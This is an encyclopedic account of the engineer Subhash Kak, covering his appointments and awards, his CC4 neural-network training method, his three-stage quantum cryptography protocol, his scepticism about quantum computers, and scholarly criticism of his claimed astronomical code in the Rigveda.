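# Subhash Kak: career, research and writings

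## Where did Subhash Kak study, teach and serve?

Subhash Kak (born 1947) is an Indian-American electrical engineer and computer scientist. He is Regents Professor Emeritus at Oklahoma State University ("Regents Professor" is a senior rank there) and sits on the council that advises India's prime minister on science. He taught in India for most of the 1970s and then in the United States for forty years.

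Kak is known in three fields that seldom overlap. Engineers know him for a fast way of training neural networks, which are computing systems made of simple connected units whose connection strengths, called weights, determine the output. He has also worked on quantum information, the study of how to store, send and process information in the states of very small physical systems such as single particles of light. Readers of Indian history know him for *The Astronomical Code of the Rigveda*, in which he argues that the arrangement of the Rigveda's hymns encodes astronomical knowledge. The Rigveda is the earliest of the Vedas, the oldest religious texts in Sanskrit. The historian of mathematics Kim Plofker and the Sanskritist Michael Witzel have rejected his claim. In debates on artificial intelligence, he argues as a computer scientist that machines cannot be conscious.

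Most accounts of his career are short notes by employers, publishers and conference hosts. They agree on the outline but differ on several dates and titles, and some have stayed online long after the positions they list changed.

### Srinagar and Delhi

Kak was born in Srinagar on 26 March 1947 and went to schools in Jammu, Kashmir and Ladakh, according to *Prof. Subhash Kak*, the profile that the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi published for its alumni award. In 2019 he told an interviewer for The Asian Age's *A Renaissance man* that he had wanted to be a writer, but he was also good at mathematics and "ended up doing engineering".

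Kak earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1967. IIT Delhi says he earned it at Jammu & Kashmir University. *Padma Shri handed over to Dr Subhash Kak in US* (2019), a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, names the Regional Engineering College in Srinagar, now the National Institute of Technology, Srinagar. Both are probably right, because engineering colleges in India commonly taught for degrees that a nearby university granted.

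He then moved to IIT Delhi and finished his doctorate in 1970. His dissertation was on communications engineering and information theory, the mathematics of how far one can compress a message and how reliably one can send it over a noisy channel. He stayed on to teach, first as a lecturer and then as an assistant professor.

Kak interrupted his years in Delhi for three research visits. Closer To Truth's *Subhash Kak*, a contributor's page for the television series on science and philosophy, dates the first two to 1975–1976, when he was visiting faculty at Imperial College London and a guest researcher at Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey. In 1977 he was at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay. Oklahoma State University calls him a British Council Fellow at Imperial, which would describe his funding and need not contradict his being visiting faculty.

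Kak's visit to Bell Laboratories led to an article with N. S. Jayant on encrypting speech by scrambling its waveform, published in the *Bell System Technical Journal* of May–June 1977. It is the oldest entry in the list of papers in Taksha's *Subhash Kak, PhD*. IIT Delhi credits him with one of the earliest patents on speech scrambling. The Indian National Science Academy gave him its Science Academy Medal in 1977, according to the Oklahoma State University Library.

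### Louisiana and Oklahoma

Kak joined Louisiana State University in Baton Rouge in 1979, as the university confirms in *Subhash C Kak*. His rank on arrival is less certain. IIT Delhi says he moved there "as a Professor", but Oklahoma State University's *The Hindu American Foundation awards Subhash Kak* (2019) says he became a professor after joining and later took the Donald C. and Elaine T. Delaune Distinguished Professorship. The second account is more likely, since the highest rank on record for him in Delhi is assistant professor, but Louisiana State gives only the year he joined. He stayed until 2007, and Louisiana State now lists him as professor emeritus, a status he holds at two universities.

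Kak's interests widened in Baton Rouge. He told The Asian Age that he had looked into some Vedic texts as an adolescent but began studying them seriously only after he came to the United States. By the time he held the Delaune chair, he was also a professor in the university's Asian Studies and Cognitive Science programs, according to *Subhash Kak*, his home page from those years. He therefore did his historical writing in the second half of his life, while holding a chair in electrical engineering.

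Kak published a 242-page autobiography, *The Circle of Memory*, with Mount Meru Publishing in 2016. The publisher's synopsis describes research "that began with computer science" and expanded to neural networks, quantum theory, the history of science and the arts. IIT Delhi gives a more exact account of how he began, with degrees in electrical engineering and early work on signals and communications. The book came out two years before his appointment to the prime minister's council and a little over two years before he retired, so it covers neither.

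In 2007 he went to Oklahoma State University in Stillwater as head of the computer science department. He transferred to electrical and computer engineering in 2014 and retired in January 2019, according to the university's *Subhash Kak to receive prestigious award from government of India* (2019), a release of 1 February 2019 that calls him "Regents Professor Emeritus". Many summaries leave out both changes or describe him as a Regents Professor who still holds his post, but the university, as his employer, is the best authority on this.

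Some sources still use his older titles. Closer To Truth lists him as Regents Professor of Computer Science, a title out of date since 2014. The World Economic Forum's *Subhash Kak* names the right department but omits "emeritus". Sivananda Bahamas, a yoga retreat where he is due to teach in March 2027, also omitted it as of October 2026. An emeritus professor keeps the title, so these descriptions have some basis, but a reader could easily think he still teaches in Stillwater.

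Kak gave Chapman University, in California, as an affiliation on a 2023 paper. Chapman's *Affiliated Scholars* did not list him among the outside members of its Institute for Quantum Studies in March 2026. Chapman's *Our People* did not list him among the staff, affiliates and collaborators of its ECHO institute in November 2025, although the institute's director, the physicist Menas Kafatos, is Kak's collaborator and will teach the 2027 course in the Bahamas with him. Both lists are later than the paper, so a visiting or courtesy appointment may have ended. It is not known what the post was or whether Chapman paid him for it.

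His other roles were advisory or honorary. The Press Trust of India reported in 2019 that he was an honorary visiting professor of engineering at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. Taksha, an institute that publishes his list of papers, names him chair of its centre for artificial intelligence and cyber security. According to Essentia Foundation's *Prof. Subhash Kak, PhD*, he also served on academic advisory committees of the Smithsonian Institution and NIST, the American standards agency, and on a committee at the research institute SRI International that considered whether computers will become conscious.

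Two sources credit Kak with a larger role in a UNESCO project on world heritage sites than the resulting study does. Closer To Truth describes him as one of the project's principal editors in 2008–2009, and the Oklahoma State library calls him editor of its work on archaeoastronomy, the study of what earlier peoples knew and did about the sky. The 2010 study, from the heritage body ICOMOS and the International Astronomical Union, lists Clive Ruggles and Michel Cotte as its editors and Kak as the author of the chapter on India. He may also have done some editorial work during its preparation.

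### The Prime Minister's science council

On 28 August 2018 the Indian government set up the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC) and made Kak a member. The founding order, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Setting up of Prime Minister's Science, Technology & Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC)* (2018), dissolved the separate bodies that had advised the cabinet and the prime minister, and gave the new council seventeen tasks. The first is to advise the prime minister on all matters of science, technology and innovation. Others are to help frame policy, to coordinate the work of the science ministries, and to start large national programmes, called missions, and see them carried out.

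News reports at the time spoke of a committee of 21. NDTV did so, and Oklahoma State University's *Subhash Kak Appointed to Prestigious Commission* (2018) had "21 members". The number is right as a count of the lines in the order, but only nine of the lines are named people:

| Places | Who filled them in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chair, K. VijayRaghavan, then Principal Scientific Adviser to the government |
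| 8 | Named members, Kak among them |
| 11 | Special invitees: the secretaries (senior civil servants) of departments such as atomic energy, space, defence research and higher education |
| 1 | Any other person whom the chair admits |

Kak was thus one of only eight ordinary members among the 21. The other seven included the mathematician Manjul Bhargava of Princeton, a former head of the Indian space agency and the industrialist Baba Kalyani.

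Less is on record about what he did on the council. In June 2019 the science minister, Harsh Vardhan, told parliament that it had met four times and that its meetings had led to nine missions, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology, electric vehicles, natural language translation and deep ocean exploration (Department of Science and Technology, *PM-STIAC*, 2019). A separate committee under the Principal Scientific Adviser directed each mission. *PM-STIAC*, a later description by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, adds that the council also oversees how departments carry out its proposals.

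Kak has published for decades in the fields of two of those missions, artificial intelligence and quantum technology, but the official papers do not establish that he had a hand in either mission. The Prime Minister's Office described one council meeting in PMIndia's *PM interacts with the members of his Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council*. The members briefed Narendra Modi on steps to encourage research, and he asked them for work on farm incomes, sickle cell anaemia, waste and cyber security. The office named only one council member, VijayRaghavan. Neither the minister's answer nor the founding order connects Kak with a particular proposal.

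He was still a member in late November 2026, according to the current membership list in the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *The Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC)*. The office has revised this page since 2018, which makes it less likely that the list is out of date. Ajay Kumar Sood, originally an ordinary member, is now listed as chair, and two other members have new descriptions to reflect posts they have since left. However, the page still describes Kak as "Professor, Oklahoma State University", nearly eight years after he retired.

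### The Padma Shri and other awards

The Padma Shri is India's fourth-highest civilian award, after the Bharat Ratna, the Padma Vibhushan and the Padma Bhushan. It recognises "distinguished service in any field" (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2019). On 25 January 2019, the ministry announced 112 Padma awards from nearly 50,000 nominations: 4 Padma Vibhushan, 14 Padma Bhushan and 94 Padma Shri. It listed Kak under "Science & Engineering-Technology", gave his country as the United States and marked him as a foreigner.

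Oklahoma State reported that four of the 112 awards went to science and engineering, but the ministry's list has five. Four people in that field received the Padma Shri, and the rocket engineer Nambi Narayanan received the higher Padma Bhushan. The Press Trust of India also reported four, but its report repeats whole sentences from the university's release, so it is not independent confirmation.

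India also gave slightly fewer awards than it announced. The Gazette of India (2019), the government's official record, lists 93 Padma Shri awards in two notifications of 11 and 16 March, which makes 111 Padma awards in all. The American Bazaar reported that the writer Gita Mehta had declined hers because a general election was near. Kak is in the first notification. The list of recipients on the website of Ram Nath Kovind, then President of India, marks him with an asterisk as absent from the ceremony. India's consul general in Houston, Anupam Ray, later handed him the medal and citation, the Press Trust of India reported on 4 June 2019.

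The Gazette lists Kak's name, country and field, which it gives as science and engineering. The field matters because his engineering and his history of ancient India have been received so differently. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2019) published a fuller description online, in a list of one-line introductions to the winners. It describes Kak as a computer scientist specialising in quantum computation and artificial intelligence, and "also a leading Indologist", a scholar of Indian history and languages. The list doesn't name the body that issued it. It may well come from the government, but the official category is firmer evidence, and that category doesn't cover his work on the Vedas.

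Two other honours do recognise that work. IIT Delhi gave him its distinguished alumni award in 2002 and praised him "as a scientist, technologist, and a historian". On 24 June 2019, at an event on Capitol Hill in Washington, the Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group for Hindu Americans, gave him its award for the advancement of Dharmic arts and sciences. The foundation gives that award for educating Americans about Hindu traditions. According to the university, Kak said he was also chosen for his work on the challenges that artificial intelligence poses for higher education.

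## What did he contribute to neural networks and quantum information?

Kak's best-known engineering work is corner classification, a method for training a neural network in a single pass through the examples. It computes the weights directly from the examples, whereas most training methods start from arbitrary weights and correct them gradually. Kak proposed it in three versions in 1992, according to Ponnath's *Instantaneously Trained Neural Networks*, a review of the field. A later version, CC4, became the main one.

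### How CC4 works

CC4 takes binary inputs, strings of 0s and 1s. Chen, Kak and Wang set out its rules in *Hybrid Neural Network Architecture for On-Line Learning* (2008). The input layer has one unit for each bit, plus a "bias" unit whose input is always 1. A layer of "hidden" units, one for each training example, sits between the input and output layers. Hidden and output units add up their weighted inputs and output 1 only if the sum is above zero.

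Training consists of these steps for each example:

1. Create a hidden unit.
2. Give its connection from each input a weight of +1 where the example has a 1, and −1 where it has a 0.
3. Give its connection from the bias unit a weight of r − s + 1. Here s is the number of 1s in the example, and r is a whole number that the designer chooses, the "radius of generalization".
4. Give its connection to the output a weight of +1 if the correct answer is 1, and −1 if it is 0.

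The bias weight makes each hidden unit respond to its own example and to similar inputs. If the input is identical to the example, the s matching 1s contribute s, and the sum is s + (r − s + 1) = r + 1. Each differing bit lowers the sum by one, because a missing 1 removes a +1 and an extra 1 adds a −1. With d differing bits, the sum is r + 1 − d, which is above zero only when d is at most r. Geometrically, each example is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and its hidden unit separates that corner and nearby corners from the rest.

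The XOR function is a small test case. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Ponnath recalls that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons, an early kind of network, could not compute it. CC4 needs four hidden units for it, one for each possible input. With r = 0 they have these weights and sums:

| Stored example | Input weights | Bias weight | Sum for 00 | Sum for 01 | Sum for 10 | Sum for 11 | Output weight |
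|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1, −1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 01 | −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | **1** | 0 | +1 |
| 11 | +1, +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | −1 |

With r = 0, exactly one hidden unit fires for each input and its output weight gives the right answer (0, 1, 1, 0), but the network has only memorised the table. With r = 1, each input also activates the units of its two neighbours, which have the opposite answer and outweigh the correct unit, so the network gets all four cases wrong. The result therefore depends heavily on r, which the designer has to choose.

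### Tests, hardware and limits

The published tests are small. *Training of CC4 Neural Network with Spread Unary Coding* (Potluri, 2015) used a grid of 11 by 16 points with a black spiral on a white background. The network had to classify each point as black or white from its row and column. Potluri wrote the coordinates in unary code, where a larger number has more 1s, because plain binary can put distant numbers close together. For example, 000000 and 100000 differ in one bit but stand for 0 and 32.

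After training on randomly chosen points, the network misclassified 31 of the 176 points with r = 1, 22 with r = 2, 36 with r = 3 and 46 with r = 4, so its lowest error rate was one in eight. The 176 points include those used in training, so the error rate on new points was probably higher, but Potluri does not say how many points were used in training.

Rajagopal's *The Basic Kak Neural Network with Complex Inputs* reports the number of misclassified points for a related network that accepts complex numbers. The network was trained on 75 points of a 256-point spiral and misclassified 23 points in its best result. Even if all 23 were outside the training set, that would be an error rate of 13% on the 181 unseen points. Neither spiral test included a rival method for comparison.

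Chen and colleagues compared corner classification with backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a network's weights step by step. They had networks of each kind predict the next value of a chaotic series, then changed the equation that generated it. The corner-classification network's error fell almost at once. The backpropagation network needed many rounds of adjustment (they stopped it after 1,886) but ended with a lower error. The researchers therefore proposed a hybrid that switches to a fast network after a sudden change and returns to the slower one once it has adjusted. For the fast network they chose FC, a relative of CC4 that accepts continuous values and made smaller errors.

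Fast training requires a large network. A million examples of a thousand bits each would need a million hidden units and about a billion weights. Ponnath recommends the method but criticizes the size of the network, which "will remain much larger than that of a backpropagation network" even if designers prune some hidden units. Ponnath also noted that nobody yet knew how such networks would perform on real-world data with changing patterns.

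Since the arithmetic is simple, several groups have built the networks in hardware. Ponnath describes a version of CC4 that Zhu and Milne built on reconfigurable chips. Zhu and Sutton did the same for FC, but replaced its usual measure of distance with ones that are easier to compute. Shortt and colleagues built an optical version, for which they had to modify the network's structure and training. These projects show that the design is practical to build, but not how accurate it is.

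IIT Delhi also credits Kak with a patent on instantaneously trained networks, in addition to his earlier one on speech scrambling. It names two uses for these networks, time-series prediction and metasearch engines, which merge the results of several search engines.

Current AI systems rely on gradient training instead. The designer fixes the number of weights in advance. A program then measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. This is slow and takes a lot of computation, but the hidden units come to respond to features that many examples share, such as an edge in a picture, whereas a CC4 unit responds only to one example and its near neighbours. A picture shifted sideways by one column can differ from the stored version in hundreds of bits, which puts it outside any useful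 radius.

In *Learning Based on CC1 and CC4 Neural Networks* (2017), Kak proposed using his networks alongside deep learning, as models of sensory and short-term memory. He did not specify how the parts would work together in an actual task.

### The three-stage protocol

Kak's main contribution to quantum information is a way to send a secret by passing a qubit back and forth. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. One can be encoded in a photon's polarization, the angle at which its light wave vibrates. He described the scheme in *A Three-Stage Quantum Cryptography Protocol*, which he posted online in 2005 and published in *Foundations of Physics Letters* in 2006.

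The usual method of quantum key distribution is BB84, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984. The sender transmits photons one way, each in one of four states, and the two parties then use an ordinary channel to compare how they prepared and measured them. In Kak's protocol, the qubit makes three trips between the parties, and all their communication is quantum.

*Noise Analysis for two Quantum Cryptography Protocols* (2012) explains the idea with a box and two padlocks. The sender, whom cryptographers call Alice, locks the box and sends it to Bob. He adds his own lock and sends it back, she removes hers, and he receives the box with only his own lock on it. In the protocol the locks are secret rotations. Suppose Alice chooses 20 degrees and Bob 50, and they have agreed that 0 degrees means the bit 0 and 90 degrees means 1:

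| Step | Angle for bit 0 | Angle for bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice prepares the photon | 0° | 90° |
| Alice adds 20° and sends it | 20° | 110° |
| Bob adds 50° and returns it | 70° | 160° |
| Alice subtracts 20° and sends it again | 50° | 140° |
| Bob subtracts 50° and measures | 0° | 90° |

Neither party tells the other the angle. An eavesdropper who measures a single photon in transit disturbs its state and gets only one yes-or-no result, which is not enough to find the angle.

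The scheme works only if the two operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, because Alice has to remove her rotation while Bob's is still applied. Rotations in one plane commute, since 20 + 50 = 50 + 20. Suppose Bob instead flipped the polarization about the horizontal axis, which turns 20 degrees into −20. Alice would subtract 20 and send −40, and Bob's second flip would leave 40 degrees instead of 0. He would then misread the bit about 41% of the time.

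The parties must also verify each other's identities. An impostor, Eve, can intercept Alice's photon at 20 degrees, add 35 of her own and return it at 55. Alice subtracts 20, Eve subtracts 35, and Eve has the bit. She can then run the protocol with Bob, posing as Alice, and pass the message on unchanged. Kak suggested adding check bits to detect tampering, but these would also arrive intact. *Comparing BB84 and Authentication-Aided Kak's Three-Stage Quantum Protocol* identifies this man-in-the-middle attack as a theoretical weakness. Kak accounted for it in his original paper, claiming perfect security only if a separate classical protocol confirms both identities. In a later version, described in *Multi-Photon Quantum Key Distribution Based on Double-Lock Encryption* (2015), Bob keeps a random selection of the signals for authentication.

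In 2019 Kak criticised commercial quantum cryptography for depending on classical authentication, which he thought made it little different from existing systems. The same criticism applies to his own protocol.

### The laboratory test

Mandal, Macdonald and colleagues (2012), including Kak, tested the protocol on a laboratory bench in *Implementation of Secure Quantum Protocol using Multiple Photons for Communication*. They turned text into bits and used two shutters and two filters to polarize a red laser beam at 0 or 90 degrees. The beam then passed through four half-wave plates, which rotate polarization. Two plates represented Alice and two represented Bob, and the team changed Alice's angles at random after every eight bits. The characters arrived at the far end, but the account of the set-up and results gives no error rate, key rate or distance. The team also assumed that the parties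 had already authenticated each other.

Mandal and colleagues argued that the protocol, unlike BB84, stays secure when a pulse contains many photons. According to *Compact Coding Using Multi-Photon Tolerant Quantum Protocols for Quantum Communication* (2016), however, the protocol resists photon-siphoning attacks only while the number of photons stays below a threshold. If Eve siphons off enough photons from each trip, she can estimate all three angles. In the worked example, she adds the first and third and subtracts the second to get the original 0 (20 + 50 − 70).

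The bench test used far too much light for single photons to matter. At its stated power of 0.8 milliwatts, the laser emits about 25 trillion photons in 10 milliseconds, the shortest time a shutter could open, and the team mention no step to dim the beam. They therefore showed that the optics carry out the steps of the protocol, but they did not test its security.

Noise is another difficulty. Thapliyal and Pathak (2018), in *Kak's three-stage protocol of secure quantum communication revisited*, calculated how several kinds would affect the protocol. In its original form, it works only under noise that rotates every photon in the same way, because other kinds do not commute with the parties' rotations. Even then, the unwanted rotations add up over the three trips. By their formula, a drift of 10 degrees per trip leaves the photon 30 degrees off, and Bob misreads a quarter of the bits unless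 he corrects for it. Photon loss also compounds. If a tenth of the photons survive each trip, only a thousandth survive all three. Kak had acknowledged that the repeated exchanges might make his protocol harder to implement.

Thapliyal and Pathak also found that the protocol can carry a message directly, without first creating a key, and does not need a quantum memory, which is expensive and still unreliable. Kak had not stressed this strength. A small group of researchers is still interested in the protocol, and *Effect of noise and topologies on multi-photon quantum protocols* (2025) cites it.

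### Two claims of priority

Oklahoma State University was wrong, on any ordinary reading, when it announced in 2018 that Kak "is the originator of one of the two methods of quantum cryptography". Thapliyal and Pathak write that many protocols followed BB84, and Kak's own paper cites Artur Ekert's 1991 scheme, which uses entangled particles.

Even on a more generous reading, where "methods" means broad families, Kak founded neither of the two that Thapliyal and Pathak describe. They divide the field by the kind of quantum states a protocol relies on, and give BB84 as the example of one family and the Goldenberg–Vaidman protocol of 1995 as the example of the other. They place Kak's protocol in the second family. He also wasn't the first to send a qubit out and back, since the "ping-pong" protocol of 2002 does that.

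Closer To Truth makes the narrower claim that his is "the only all-quantum protocol for public-key cryptography". Kak himself described it as based on public-key cryptography, but that term usually means that one key is public, and in his protocol both parties keep their keys secret. It is safer to credit him with a distinctive three-trip protocol.

The claim about quantum neural computing, which means neural networks that use quantum states, is better supported. The Oklahoma State University Library says that Kak was the first to have the idea. Academic Influence, a website that ranks scholars, dates his paper *On Quantum Neural Computing* to 1995. The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley presented his paper *Quantum Learning* at a symposium in Finland that August. Kak was one of the first two people known to have published on the subject, but two papers from the same year are weak evidence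 of who had the idea first, and the library gives no other evidence.

### His doubts about quantum computers

Although Kak works on quantum information, he doubts that useful quantum computers will ever exist. His doubts go back at least to 2003, when he published *General qubit errors cannot be corrected*, which appears in Taksha's list. In 2019, soon after Google announced that a quantum machine had far outpaced classical computers on one task, he made his case to a general audience in The Conversation with *A quantum computing future is unlikely due to random hardware errors*.

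His argument starts from the small random errors that all hardware makes. A classical computer removes them by rounding, so that 3.45 becomes 3, and by storing extra copies of each bit. If it stores 0 as 000, it can read 001 as 0. Qubits lose their state in a fraction of a second, and no one can copy an unknown qubit to make spares. An error-correcting code also can't fix errors that were in the data before encoding. Machines in 2019 had fewer than 100 qubits, and Kak thought that useful ones would probably need hundreds of thousands. He concluded that error correction was so hard that no one would build general-purpose quantum computers on a commercial scale.

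Quantum codes obey the ban on copying. They spread one "logical" qubit over many entangled physical qubits and measure only relations among these, which reveals errors without revealing the stored state. The measurement also turns a slight drift into either no error or a definite one, which serves the same purpose as rounding. Neither quantum nor classical codes can correct errors in the incoming data, but a quantum computer can start from a simple known state.

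In 2019, it was still uncertain whether real hardware would be good enough for quantum error correction. A larger error-correcting code uses more qubits, which creates more places for errors to occur, so it helps only if the error rate of each part is below a certain threshold. Below that threshold, each increase in the code's size cuts the logical error rate by a constant factor. Google reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its hardware was below the threshold.

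Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the strongest evidence against Kak's argument. At the company Quantinuum they stored a logical qubit in a processor made of trapped barium ions and ran 20 rounds of error checks in each trial:

| Physical qubits used | Trials | Failures | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
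| 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

Each step up in size cut the error rate about twelvefold. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reported the lowest rate as a record. That rate is based on only three failures, and the team gives a range of 3 to 9 in a million, but the downward trend is clear. They also found no sign of errors that persist over many rounds, which would be harder to correct. If one more step cut the rate by the same factor, about 120 physical qubits would give less than one error in two million rounds.

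Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of logical qubits and found about 70 errors per million operations in the larger of two codes. They tested only a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, and their processor had too few qubits to repeat the test with the largest code.

Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have run complete algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits, without establishing that the whole computation was protected from errors, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to finish a calculation beyond the reach of leading classical methods in about 15 minutes, as IBM announced in *IBM and The University of Chicago Demonstrate Quantum Advantage* (2026). The technical paper, *Sampling hard circuits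 with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), shows that they detected errors and discarded the faulty runs. Discarding runs becomes wasteful as calculations grow, because fewer runs survive.

Kak was therefore wrong to treat random errors as a fundamental barrier, since on good enough hardware a larger code makes a stored qubit more reliable. His commercial forecast has not been settled. The 2026 experiments used around a hundred physical qubits, while he thought hundreds of thousands were necessary. However, Lavasani and colleagues expect that trapped-ion machines could use much smaller codes than earlier results on other hardware suggested.

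## What has he claimed about ancient Indian science, and how have scholars judged it?

Kak's publications on ancient India, listed in *History of Science, Vedic Studies, Astronomy*, begin in 1986. Papers on Sanskrit grammar, the undeciphered Indus script and early astronomy followed in 1987. His work on grammar is the least disputed. His claims about the Rigveda and the origin of the Indo-Aryans, the people who composed the Vedas, have met strong resistance.

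### Grammar and script

Panini, who probably lived in the fifth or fourth century BCE, described Sanskrit in nearly 4,000 short rules. Some build words from roots and endings, and others determine which rule applies when two conflict. In "The Paninian approach to natural language processing" (1987), Kak proposed this grammar as a model for programs that handle ordinary language. In "Panini's grammar and computer science" (1993), he and the Sanskritist Saroja Bhate argued that Panini's rules operate on symbols much as a computer program does. Linguists had long admired Panini for this, and Indian computer scientists have since built language software on Panini's account of how nouns relate to verbs.

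The Indus script is a set of signs on seals and tablets from the Indus, or Harappan, civilisation, whose cities flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE. In "A frequency analysis of the Indus script" (1988), Kak compared the script's most common signs with the most common letters of Brahmi, the earliest Indian script that scholars can read, and argued that the two scripts are related. The evidence is thin, because more than 1,500 years separate the Indus cities from the first securely dated Brahmi inscriptions, and simple shapes often resemble each other by chance. Nobody has found a text in both the Indus script and a known one, which would allow a test. Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in 2004 that the signs were not writing, but other researchers dispute this.

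### The Rigveda as an altar

Kak dates his best-known idea to November 1992, when a magazine article reminded him that the sun and the moon look almost the same size from the earth. He recounts in *The Astronomical Code of the Ṛgveda* (Kak, 2011), the third edition of his 1994 book, that he felt this had something to do with the structure of the Rigveda and went to check the hymn counts. About two months later, he announced the discovery in *The Rigveda* (Kak, 1993), on a mailing list for scholars of ancient India.

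The Rigveda has 1,017 main hymns in ten books:

| Book | Hymns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 191 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 4 | 58 |
| 5 | 87 |
| 6 | 75 |
| 7 | 104 |
| 8 | 92 |
| 9 | 114 |
| 10 | 191 |

Kak treats the collection as a symbolic fire altar. Vedic priests built brick altars in five layers, and later ritual texts explicitly connect the altars with the year and its 360 days. He therefore stacks the ten books in five layers of two and looks for astronomical numbers in this arrangement. Books 4, 6, 8 and 9, which he calls the spine of the altar, have 339 hymns in total, exactly a third of 1,017.

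He explains 339 by the distance to the sun, which is about 108 times the sun's diameter. A half-circle with that radius, running from horizon to horizon, would fit about 339 suns side by side, since π × 108 ≈ 339. He believes the arrangers knew this and chose the hymn counts to record it.

However, Kak tried three ways of stacking the books and rejected two because their totals had "no apparent order". He therefore chose the layout using the same numbers he wanted to explain.

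His reading of the altars depends on similar choices. The ritual texts describe altars of 95 sizes, from 7½ to 101½ units of area. Kak takes each size to stand for one year and infers a 95-year calendar cycle. He counts the year in tithis, each a thirtieth of a lunar month, and supposes that priests used a year of 372 tithis and subtracted 90 tithis at the end of each cycle. That gives an average year of 365.24675 days, less than seven minutes too long. In 1993 he presented this figure as the Vedic Indians' own, but the correction of 90 is his inference, and by his own calculation from modern values it should have been 89.

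### Venus and the other planets

The boldest part of the code concerns the planets. A planet's synodic period is the time it takes to return to the same position relative to the sun, as seen from the earth. For Venus this is 583.92 days. Kak adds the hymns in Books 1, 5, 9 and 10:

191 + 87 + 114 + 191 = 583

The total is within a day of the true period. He finds a selection of books for each of the other planets visible to the naked eye:

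| Planet | Synodic period in days | Books added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 115.88 | 3, 4 | 120 |
| Venus | 583.92 | 1, 5, 9, 10 | 583 |
| Mars | 779.94 | 1, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 779 |
| Jupiter | 398.88 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 398 |
| Saturn | 378.09 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 377 |

Kak also looks for the planets' periods measured in tithis, and for the time each planet takes to circle the sun. To match the latter, he sometimes multiplies two numbers. He gives Jupiter's 4,332 days as roughly 62 × 70 and Saturn's 10,760 days as roughly 92 × 117, though no book has 70 or 117 hymns.

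To rule out coincidence, he notes that the possible selections of books produce 461 different totals up to 1,017. If these were spread evenly, a number picked at random would have slightly less than an even chance of being among them. All 23 of the astronomical numbers he counts are among them, and he puts the probability of that at about three in ten million. For the ten most important numbers alone, he estimates about one in 4,300.

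Kim Plofker identified the flaw in this calculation in a 1996 review for the journal *Centaurus*, the relevant half of which Witzel (2000) posted online in *Kak review, part II*. Sums of this kind cluster in the middle of their range, and 320 of the 461 lie between 301 and 800, where most of the planetary periods also fall. Because of this clustering, and because Kak accepts errors of at least one day, Plofker concluded that the matches had "no statistical significance whatever".

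A direct count illustrates her point. Each book is either in the sum or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible selections. Of the 500 whole numbers from 301 to 800, 494 equal one of the resulting totals or differ from one by a single unit. Kak's list has nine planetary periods in that range: the synodic periods of Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, in days and again in tithis, and the 687 days that Mars takes to circle the sun. Nine numbers picked blindly from the same range would all find a match about 90% of the time, before anyone multiplied anything. (This count is an illustration made from the hymn totals and does not come from Plofker's review.)

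The method fails for Mercury's period in days, which falls outside the crowded range. No selection of books gives 115, 116 or 117. Kak instead uses 120, which he explains as a third of 360. He does get a match for Mercury in tithis, at 118.

The mathematician S. G. Dani had already criticised the code in 1994 in *Current Science*, where Kak had published a summary of it that year. Dani considered the hypothesis speculative and its details vague, and he too found the results statistically insignificant.

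For comparison, Kak's book also tests another traditional division of the Rigveda, into eight parts. Sums of their hymn counts match only two of ten planetary numbers, about what he expects from chance. This is a poor control because the eight parts are of similar length, from 116 to 146 hymns, so their sums fall into separate clumps. For example, no selection of them gives a total between 540 and 601, which rules out a match for Venus.

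Kak does not answer Plofker's statistical argument in the 2011 edition's chapter on the code, which still includes the probability calculation. In October 2000 he wrote a general defence of his field, which Subrahmanya forwarded to the mailing list (*"Science" in India*, 2000). Kak said he knew of "just one small review" that had found fault, and that journal editors had not thought it weighty, though at least three critical notices were in print by then.

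### The arrangement of the hymns

Witzel objects that the counts behind the code come from the arrangement of the hymns, which is later than the hymns themselves. In *Fuzzy Vedic 'science' I*, Witzel (2000) writes that editors probably arranged the collection around 1200 BCE, and that a scholar named Shakalya fixed the surviving version some centuries later. Other versions differed slightly. If there were a code, it would therefore show what the editors knew, and could not by itself date the hymns.

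Kak agrees that someone arranged the hymns after they were composed, but disagrees about when and why. He follows the tradition that credits the sage Vyasa and suggests that the knowledge of the planets may have been Vyasa's own.

A simpler explanation for the order already exists. Witzel points out that each of the core books, 2 to 7, belongs to a family of poets. Within a book, the hymns are grouped by god, from the largest group to the smallest, and hymns with more verses come before shorter ones. Anyone who knew a hymn's poet, god and metre could find its place, which is very useful to people who memorise texts and have no writing. Hermann Oldenberg had worked out these rules by 1888, and Witzel complains that Kak does not mention them.

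The same rules show that some hymns were added or merged later, which changes the totals. In *Fuzzy Vedic 'science' II*, Witzel (2000) lists twelve added hymns in the four books whose hymns add up to Kak's 339. Without them the total is 327. Two are in Book 9, so the sum for Venus falls from 583 to 581.

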